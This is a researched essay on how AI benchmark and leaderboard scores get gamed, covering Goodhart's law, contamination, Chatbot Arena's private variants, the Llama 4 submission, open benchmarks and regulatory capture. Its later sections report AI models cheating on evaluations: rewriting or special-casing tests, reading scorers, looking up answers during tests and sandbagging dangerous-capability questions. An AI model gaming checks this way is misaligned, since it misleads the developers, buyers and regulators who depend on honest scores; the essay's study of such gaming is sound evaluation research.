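# Decentralisation, open source and regulation as defences against gaming in AI evaluation, and the risk of regulatory capture

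## How evaluation scores are gamed, and who controls each step

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of programming problems a model solves, and a leaderboard ranks models by that number. The developer is the company or group whose model is tested, and the evaluator is whoever sets, runs or scores the test. The two are often the same company.

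Benchmark scores influence purchasing, investment, regulation and research funding. AI companies promote new models with coding scores, and their customers use the same scores to choose tools, as Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes several feedback loops around benchmarks, including one in which investors fund high scorers and so make high scores more valuable. Benchmarks also help determine which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that a poor result on a speech benchmark in 1987 helped bring on a long slump in AI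 funding, and that an image benchmark, ImageNet, helped end it in 2012.

Developers have strong reasons to raise their evaluation scores, and building a better model is only one way to do it. Metric gaming means raising a score in ways that do not improve the quality it is meant to measure. This definition does not require intent, so a developer can game a benchmark by accident. Three structural remedies recur in proposals to stop gaming: spreading control of evaluation over many parties, making tasks and scoring open, and having the state require outside evaluation.

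### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The problem behind gamed evaluation scores is older than modern AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit the better-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, mention everyday cases such as schools that teach to the test and programmers who write long, repetitive code because their managers count lines.

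A measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about is a proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which a proxy and its goal come apart. (They call whoever steers by the proxy "the regulator", and a schoolteacher can be a regulator in that sense. Everywhere else here the word means a public body.)

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, picking the highest value of the proxy also selects for lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In AI, Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, tested one model, gpt-oss, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and randomness settings. With so few questions, those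 differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs under identical settings varied about as much. If a buyer ranks five nearly equal models on a single run of this test, the top score is probably partly due to luck.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy moves into a range where it no longer tracks the goal as it did before. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from public Python projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes tests it never sees. The score was a strong signal of progress when the benchmark came out in August 2024, but stopped being one as models neared the top. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model often failed. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws, mostly tests that reject correct code. On problems like those,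 having seen the original solution in training helps a model far more than being better at programming. OpenAI concluded that further improvements increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting the score.

In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, after which scores on two different tests no longer correlate as they did before. The closest AI counterpart is optimising a model for multiple-choice questions, which Eriksson and colleagues include in their review. A model that gets better at eliminating wrong options scores higher on every multiple-choice benchmark, whatever the subject. A laboratory that uses such scores to guide its own research misleads itself, even without an opponent.

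Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 with impressive benchmark results. Yann LeCun later said, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported. Readers would naturally have assumed that the published scores belonged to one model.

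The variants often occur together, and the SWE-bench case has elements of several. They are still worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Adding questions and repeating runs reduces noise but doesn't stop a developer from swapping models between tests.

### What selecting on a score rewards

It helps to write the score as a sum:

score = true quality + exploitable part + noise

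Esposito and Zhang (2026) use a model of this form in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. Their middle term covers any predictable gap between score and quality, whether from leaked questions or from tuning to the test. They also divide the noise by a "validity" term, which falls as models master the easier questions, so an ageing benchmark gets noisier as well as easier to exploit.

Ignoring noise, a model's score is the sum of its true quality and an exploitable part. If model A has a quality of 70 and an exploitable part of 2, it scores 72. If model B has a quality of 66 and an exploitable part of 9, it scores 75, so a customer who sees only the totals picks the worse model. Suppose A's developer has ten weeks until the next launch, and each week can add either one point of quality through real improvement or two points to the exploitable part through tuning to the test. Ten weeks of real improvement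 would produce a score of 82 and a quality of 80, while ten weeks of tuning would produce a score of 92 and leave quality at 70. A developer who chooses real improvement would therefore lose the customer to a similar developer who tunes to the test.

The same thing happens on average across many models. Suppose that true quality and the exploitable part of the score are independent and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 8 and 6 points. A lead over the average then splits in proportion to the variances, 64 to 36, so a model that scores 10 points above average owes, on average, 6.4 of those points to quality and 3.6 to gaming. If developers catch up with each other and the standard deviation of quality falls to 3 points, the split becomes 9 to 36, and only 2 of the 10 points reflect quality. Quality's share falls because the models have become more alike in quality, even though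 gaming has not increased. Leaderboards are therefore probably least trustworthy for comparing a few leading models of similar ability, which is where people read them most closely.

The harm from gaming depends on how often the measure is very far from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the gap between the two follows a normal distribution, their correlation among top scorers fades very slowly as selection gets stricter. If large gaps are common enough (technically, if the gap has a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal), the correlation at the top turns negative, and pushing the measure up makes the goal worse. They call the case where the measure becomes useless weak Goodhart, and the case where it becomes harmful strong Goodhart. For thick-tailed errors, they suggest that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 cannot safely select a group narrower than the top 14%, and that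 selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Benchmark scores have a ceiling, so the theorem does not carry over exactly, but a trick that lifts a model from zero to full marks is a similar kind of large error.

### Four kinds of gaming

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It is often accidental, since developers train on web text, which can include the questions. Eriksson and colleagues describe a test that used problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact problem details for some tasks.

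Training on the test task is subtler than contamination. The developer trains on many questions with the same format and style of problem as the test, but not on the test questions themselves. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes this as the suspected route to high scores on SWE-bench, with effects close to memorisation. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) treats tuning of this general sort as less severe than contamination. It is hard to distinguish from honest training, because practice at fixing bugs does make a model better at fixing bugs. It becomes gaming to the extent that the gain disappears on bugs of a different style. Keeping the test questions secret stops contamination but does little to prevent this kind of training, since the developer only has to know what the test looks like.

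Selective reporting does not change the model. The developer games the results by leaving out runs, model versions or whole benchmarks, though every number it does publish may be correct.

Exploiting the scoring program means getting it to accept an output that doesn't solve the task. A team at Berkeley built an agent that did this on eight benchmarks and scored 100% on six of them, as Buntz reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (2026). A capable model can also find such a trick on its own, without the developer intending it.

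### From choosing the test to overseeing it

Several parties handle an evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), an international network, wrote guidance for outside evaluators that goes through the steps in order, from setting objectives to designing and running the test. Payment and oversight belong with these steps, since they affect all of them.

Benchmark writers choose what to test, and they increasingly work for AI companies. Baack and colleagues examined the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of the people who wrote the benchmarks in those announcements, 43.9% were in industry, 39.0% in academia and 0.4% in government. For benchmarks released in 2025 and featured by Western developers, the industry share was 64.5%. A company that helps define a test can favour the skills its models already have without breaking any rule.

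Academic groups and firms that hire experts write many of the tasks, and contamination often starts at this step. SWE-bench took its problems from 12 public code repositories, so the answers were online before the benchmark existed. Careless task-writing makes contamination worse. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Replacing questions that are no longer useful is expensive. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost rises faster and faster as models improve, because few experts can still write questions that distinguish between the best models, and that a private benchmark producer spends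 too little on this because most of the benefit goes to others.

Whoever runs the model chooses the prompt, the computing environment and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and operates it as an agent. For a launch announcement, the developer normally makes these choices. According to Epoch AI, switching only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Independent evaluators can make these choices themselves, but they still depend on someone else for access to the model, and scores can vary with the interface used. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on one agent benchmark between its own interface and a standard one.

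Control over access also leaves room for deception. Gasser and colleagues compare it with the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and changed the car's behaviour during them. They add that AI models can adapt to test conditions without being told to. When a test measures dangerous abilities, a low score benefits the developer, who may therefore want the model to underperform, a practice researchers call sandbagging. In one 2024 experiment, prompts were enough to make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do badly on questions about dangerous capabilities while maintaining their general scores.

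Whoever runs the test usually also scores it, using a program that the benchmark's creators wrote. Simple programs look for the letter of the right multiple-choice answer, and coding benchmarks run a suite of tests. Others ask a second language model to grade the answers, and the choice of that model can change the result considerably. Weak scoring methods are easier to exploit, and if whoever runs the test can choose the grading model, they can tune that choice to improve the score.

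The developer regains control at the publishing step, unless an outside leaderboard controls it. Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks in their sample of announcements, and 63.2% of those benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements. Some of this variation is legitimate, since the maker of a speech model has no use for a mathematics test, but it leaves customers with few shared benchmarks for comparing models. Even a shared benchmark may not help them compare models. In the first week of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the best published scores for agentic coding. Marie (2026) objects in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that developers often publish such results with very little information about the prompts, tools or sampling they used.

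Reporting only the best of several runs raises a score by a predictable amount. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten will be about 3 points above the average. Developers exploited the same effect on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, by privately testing many model versions. Dave and colleagues include this practice in their simulation of the evaluation market, where a model's published score is always its highest so far.

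Money can compromise any of these steps. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's creation of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The two organisations kept this quiet until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised its FrontierMath result. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft write that such behaviour invalidates the very idea of evaluation. That seems too strong, because they present no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise; the damage was that outsiders could not check. The wider risk is evaluator capture, in which a private evaluator changes its tests or findings to favour those it evaluates because of money, access or career ties.

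Oversight is the step most likely to be missing. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts for replicating the results, and another that found information on overlap between training and test data for nine of 30 models. Public regulators can read leaderboards, technical reports and audits but cannot observe a model's abilities directly, so problems in the earlier steps affect their judgments too. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail, with leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

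### What the three remedies mean

Each remedy takes some of these steps out of the developer's control or lets others see them. But the names of these remedies are used for very different arrangements.

Strictly, evaluation is decentralised when no single party controls the tasks, the scoring and the published result. People also use the word more loosely, to mean that many people write the tasks, that many people judge the answers, or that many parties own the platform. A system can have one of these features without the others. Chatbot Arena has many voters but one operator. Thousands of volunteers could likewise send questions to a single company that decides which to keep and whose results to show. For any system described as decentralised, it matters which step is shared and who controls the steps before and after it.

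"Open" is just as slippery:

- Open tasks let anyone check the questions for errors, and let anyone train on them.
- Open scoring code lets outsiders find bugs, including outsiders who would like to use them.
- Open logs, the records of what a model did during a test, can reveal a cheat afterwards, though they may also give away the questions.
- Open weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, allow others to rerun a test without going through the developer's interface. They do not show what the model trained on.

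Very few developers release more than their models' weights. Of the 139 releases that Baack and colleagues studied, 94 were open-weight and only 10 were fully open-source. Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing a benchmark's questions makes it less useful over time, while publishing its procedures makes it more trustworthy. If they are right, a demand for "more openness" is too vague to act on unless it specifies what should be published.

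Regulation is the proposed defence in the third case. A state can require developers to submit to outside evaluation and give evaluators access that they could not negotiate for themselves. This defence fails through regulatory capture, when a public regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Regulatory capture and evaluator capture can each happen without the other. For example, an independent regulator may rely in good faith on reports from evaluators who need the developer's next contract, or honest evaluators may report to a regulator that does not want to act. Gasser and colleagues propose, among other safeguards, using several evaluators with different incentives, which brings some decentralisation into regulation.

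## Chatbot Arena: many voters, one operator

Chatbot Arena is the best-known attempt to let the public judge AI models. A visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023, later took the name LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. Visitors have submitted more than 10 million votes, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite its rankings when they launch models.

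In Chatbot Arena, voters write the questions and judge the answers, while the operator decides which models take part, how often each one appears, which votes to discard, how to turn votes into scores, and which scores to publish. Arena is therefore a good test of what happens when many people do the judging in an evaluation but one party controls it.

### How votes become a ranking

Ranking models by the percentage of votes they win would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives every model a rating and assumes that the difference between two ratings determines how often one beats the other. On Arena's scale, which comes from the Elo system in chess, the formula is:

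P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of the time. The software finds the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most likely. This lets it compare two models that have never been paired directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

The top ratings are very close together. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the top model on the leaderboard beat the 20th only 58% of the time. By the formula above, that is a lead of 56 points over 19 places, or about 3 points a place. A rating error of 10 or 20 points, which would hardly change how often a model wins, can therefore move it several places.

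### What the operator controlled

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough outside study of the site. It combines several sources covering 2 million paired comparisons, or "battles", between 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena's public data leaves out battles involving unreleased models. To find those, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. The counts are approximate because models sometimes get this wrong.

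Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard and the startup Reka had one. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. A developer could see how its variants scored, release the best one and withdraw the others without the public ever learning about them.

The operator also decided how often each model appeared. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of all battles, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. A model that appears more often gets a more precise rating. It also brings its developer more data, because a developer that runs its own model sees every question the site sends to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared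 29.7%.

To test how much this data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge and a small Llama model as the opponent.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
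|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model got much better at answering Arena's questions but no better at general knowledge. This is training on the test task, and changing the questions every day does little to prevent it. New questions make it hard to memorise answers, but 7.3% of the questions people asked in December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

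Removing models can distort the ranking too. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had cut the appearances of 205 models to almost nothing without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had 47 names. Open-weight models were somewhat more likely to disappear than proprietary ones (88% against 80%). A retired model keeps a rating based on the questions people asked before it was retired, and those questions change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of all four. The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but doesn't measure its effect on the real leaderboard.

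### What it is worth to publish only the best variant

Suppose a developer enters N equally good variants and publishes only the highest rating. This has the same effect as reporting only the best of several runs. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of σ, the expected gain is roughly

gain ≈ σ√(2 ln N)

For 27 variants, the formula gives 2.6σ. It overestimates when N is small, and for normally distributed errors the true figure is about 2.0σ.

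An experiment on the live site gives a realistic value for σ. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The margin of error was about 21 points either way, which implies a σ of about 11. The best of 27 equally good variants would therefore gain about 22 points on average (the rough formula gives 28). At 3 points a place, it would rise about seven places without any improvement in the model.

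The error shrinks as votes accumulate. For evenly matched models, σ is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. Arena's reply to the study put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The same calculation gives 14 points, so Arena's figure is plausible. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on a spread between variants that the researchers had simply chosen. On random error, Arena's argument is stronger.

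Votes cast after a model's release shrink the gain further. If a model collects 1,000 votes in private testing and 2,000 more after release, all counted equally, an initial gain of 22 points falls to about 7. Hays and colleagues point out that the gain disappears if the operator discards the private votes.

But a developer's variants are rarely identical. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which the company had considered good enough to release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Part of that difference may be luck, but any part that reflects voters' preferences will persist as more votes come in. Arena regards this as a benefit because testing helps developers find their best models, but that is true only if voters prefer the better answers. A developer with 27 variants can pick the one whose style pleases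 voters most, and later votes will favour it too.

Developers can gain an advantage even without private testing. Hays and colleagues used Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 to simulate developers openly entering copies of the same model. A single extra copy moved some models up by seven places or more, because each copy is another chance to get a lucky rating. They propose making every developer rank its own models in advance, then capping each model's rating at the lowest rating among the models its developer ranked above it. The developer has to choose its favourite before the votes come in, so an extra copy brings almost no advantage. A developer might still rank its models dishonestly, for instance to stop another model's unlucky rating from lowering that of an open-weight model that could win its own category.

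### The Llama 4 submission

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick and attributed it to "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download.

The experimental version took second place. Its answers were longer than usual, with more formatting and many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It dropped to fifth under Arena's style control setting, which adjusts the ratings for features such as length and formatting. When Arena tested the standard version, it came 32nd. The fall in rank exaggerates the difference, because many models had almost the same rating. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 models it was tracking at the time of release, on an index that combines many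 benchmarks.

It is less clear whether Meta broke any rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name of its entry. But readers could not tell from the entry that the rating belonged to a different model from the one they could download. Arena responded that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for anyone to inspect.

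Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed reports of uneven quality on early technical problems. His denial is compatible with LeCun's later admission, since a team can pick a different model for each benchmark without training on the test questions.

More voters would not have prevented this. The people who voted for the experimental version may well have preferred its answers. The misleading step came afterwards, when Meta used their votes to advertise another model, and only Meta and the operator could have stopped that.

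### Rigged votes, careless votes and shared tastes

A developer could also try to influence the votes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a vote between two models can change a third model's rank by changing its rivals' ratings. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested dishonest voting, questions chosen to suit one model, and the entry of extra copies of other models, using a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Each method could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and a combination could raise one by up to 45. Gains of two or three places required less than 2% of the votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* also reports that software could identify open-weight models from their answers with a precision of over 80%, so hiding the models' names offers limited protection.

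The largest gains came in tests that allowed up to 10,000 manipulated votes, about a tenth of the data. The earlier *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used a much larger set of about 1.7 million past votes and still found that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's rank. The experiments used past votes, so they don't show that anyone has rigged the live leaderboard. Arena also has defences that the experiments only partly reproduce, including limits on votes from one internet address and checks for bots and suspicious voters.

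Careless voting does a different kind of damage by squeezing the ratings together. If a quarter of voters chose at random, a model that should win 58% of its battles would win 56%, and its lead would shrink from 56 rating points to about 42. Random votes don't favour any model, so with enough votes the order would stay the same, but the smaller gaps give luck more influence on the ranking.

Shared tastes are harder to deal with because adding voters does not average them out. If most voters are impressed by long, confident answers, more votes will only measure that preference more precisely. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) similarly argues that preference votes reward answers that seem helpful and only weakly penalise those that are false, dishonest or unsafe. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so a well-written mistake is hard for them to spot.

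Arena's voters are not typical of the public either. They are disproportionately software developers, according to Singh and colleagues, who report that a published sample of 33,000 conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A bank choosing a model for customer service would learn little from their preferences.

### Arena's reply to its critics

Arena disputed most of Singh and colleagues' findings. Its objection to the simulation was strong, but its other points varied in strength.

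Arena stated that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8% as the critics had claimed. The two sides were mostly counting different things. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counts open-weight models, with 29.7% of the data, separately from fully open-source ones, with 8.9%. Together they account for 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Arena also denied that training on its data had more than doubled a model's performance on the leaderboard. The experiment used ArenaHard, which has fixed questions and an AI judge, whereas the leaderboard depends on human votes. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but its direction is harder to dismiss because ArenaHard's results correlate very closely with Arena's own rankings.

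Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B overlapped, so their ratings did not really differ. But the leaderboard still ranked one copy several places above the other. Arena did not allow ties in its ranks when Hays and colleagues wrote in 2026.

Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It replied that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies tested more because they built more. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It added that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants. If some developers didn't know they could do this, they didn't have the same opportunity,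 even if Arena would have let anyone who asked do so.

Arena explained that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. This makes sense for a free service that wants people to come back, but it also gives the developers already in the lead the most data on what voters like.

The study's lead author and several co-authors work for Cohere, which sells language models and competes with the companies that did best on Arena. They disclose this in the paper and explain that the study began after they noticed one of their own models appeared less often than its proprietary rivals. Other co-authors include researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT. Cohere's involvement is a reason to be careful with the study's more interpretive claims, such as the large gains in the simulation. It matters less for the count of silently retired models, which comes from Arena's own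 published statistics.

### New rules and a new business

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the version of 30 April 2026, a developer must confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. The developer must release the model within two weeks of its score and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. These rules would have prevented Meta from using the experimental Llama 4 rating, provided that Arena noticed the difference.

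LMArena also now labels ratings from private tests as preliminary. In its reply to the critics, it had promised this only for developers that tested more than 10 models at once, and only until 2,000 new votes came in. Its later policy applies the label to any model whose votes date from before its release, until the model has collected enough new ones, which removes most of the gain from luck.

Singh and colleagues thought the most urgent change was to publish every variant's score permanently. They also wanted a limit on private variants, and suggested three at a time. Arena has kept its approach to both. It explains in its notes on models with codenames that developers test different numbers of variants "depending on their needs", and only the variant they release goes on the public leaderboard. People reading the leaderboard still can't tell how many variants a developer tried.

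Arena incorporated as a business in April 2025 and in September began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other companies detailed analysis of how their models perform with Arena's users. The service's annualised revenue was $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026, The Next Web reported. Customers pay for what they use, so this income is less predictable than a subscription. Investors have put in $250 million, including $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, as LMArena (2026) announced.

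OpenAI, Google and xAI all use Arena's evaluations, according to Pulse 2.0's *LMArena*. Arena therefore earns money from the kind of companies it ranks, and earns more when they test more. This creates a risk of evaluator capture, although none of the criticisms above includes evidence that a payment has changed a ranking. The risk is mostly in less visible decisions, such as how many private variants to allow or how often to show a model. A choice that pleases a large customer can also look like good service to visitors. Competition might restrain those decisions, but Yupp, the only other startup that ranked models by public votes, shut down in March 2026.

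## Open tasks, open scoring code and open models

Chatbot Arena's users could not see much of what critics objected to, including private model variants and the removal of models without notice. An open evaluation would avoid this problem because anyone could read the questions, run the scoring program and repeat the test. But the developers of the models being tested would have the same access, and an AI agent can sometimes read the scoring program directly.

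### What outsiders can do with an open test

The case for openness is that outsiders can find errors the evaluator missed, rerun published results, check that two scores came from the same test, and dispute whether the score measures the right thing.

The evidence is strongest on errors. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited version 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Fixing the defects raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed their order (the rank correlation was 0.958). A buyer choosing between those agents would have lost little by using the original scores, but those scores understated what the agents could do. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* also reports implementation flaws in more than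 half of the agent benchmarks it covers, including one that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

Reruns have mostly supported the scores that developers report. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA-Diamond scores with its own independent runs for models released between 2023 and 2025, and most matched closely. Developers may be honest about this test partly because it is easy to rerun. The comparison also can't detect contamination, since a model that has memorised the answers will score equally well whoever runs the test.

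Scores on the same benchmark can be hard to compare because evaluators run it differently. Epoch AI found that four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond used four different prompts, with default temperatures (a setting for how random the answers are) ranging from 0 to 1. Agents' scores also depend on the computers used to run the tests. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's system shut down any task that exceeded its allotted resources, even briefly.

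Such differences can remain even when the code is open, but published records help people notice them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify which setting to use, and that CAISI learned of the difference from logs the other evaluators had posted.

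The last premise concerns the choice of metric. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven software tests it was asked for. The tests worked, but the agent put them in a new file, and the scoring rubric required an existing one. The researchers, who work at the AI data company Scale AI, count this as a pass the agent didn't earn. A customer who only wants working tests might disagree, but can object to the rubric only if it is published.

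### Reading the test and training for it

The oldest objection to openness is that a published test becomes training data. Public access to the problems in SWE-bench Verified helped auditors find flaws in them, but it also helped models learn the answers.

Experts had tried to get the benchmark right. Before its release in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In the audit that led OpenAI to drop the benchmark in February 2026, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 selected problems. OpenAI sorted the faults into three groups:

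- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over a detail of implementation. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description left out. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

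Together these make up the 59.4% that news reports repeated. That is a share of the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because models often failed them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 in the full benchmark. If a model could solve those 82 only by having seen the answers, the highest score it could legitimately get would be about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure improvement.

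The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of open-source models. But OpenAI's evidence also implicated its own GPT-5.2, which makes a purely self-serving motive less likely. Ganhotra makes the better criticism that OpenAI published its findings without identifying the problems it had judged flawed, so nobody else can recalculate old scores using only the sound ones.

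In July 2026, five months after recommending SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, OpenAI audited the public part of the benchmark, found about 30% of the tasks broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The best score on that part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models improved a great deal over that time, so exposure to the test does not explain the whole rise. But according to Ganhotra, OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun adding notes about memorisation to their own results.

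Older coding benchmarks show the same pattern. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two, HumanEval and MBPP, in which models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap would exist without any leak, because common kinds of problem are easier to learn.

An agent with internet access can look up the answers during a test, even if it never trained on them. NIST's *Background* reports that Scale AI caught models doing this, and found that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered scores by about 15%.

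### Reading the scorer during the test

The second objection is that a model can satisfy the scorer without doing the task if it can read the scoring code. Publishing the code is different from giving the model access to it during the task. A model may work on an isolated computer that doesn't contain the published scoring program, or it may be free to open a folder that contains a secret one.

METR, which tests the abilities of advanced models, published the best-known comparison in 2025. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. Buntz reports that every run on some RE-Bench tasks involved cheating. According to Luo and colleagues, METR suggested that cheating may have been more common on RE-Bench partly because models could see the scoring function. But the two sets also contain different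 kinds of task, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the scorer.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating in a controlled experiment. It altered the tests for ordinary coding problems so that they contradicted the instructions. If the correct answer was 2, for example, the altered test might require 3. It told models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests, so they could pass only by cheating. On one version built from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks. Some models rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

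Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable problems. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored those scores but still allowed some cheating. The near-zero result is partly due to the experiment's design, because a model can hardly guess which wrong answer a hidden test requires. It shows that a model needs access to the tests to succeed at this kind of cheating, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model would try.

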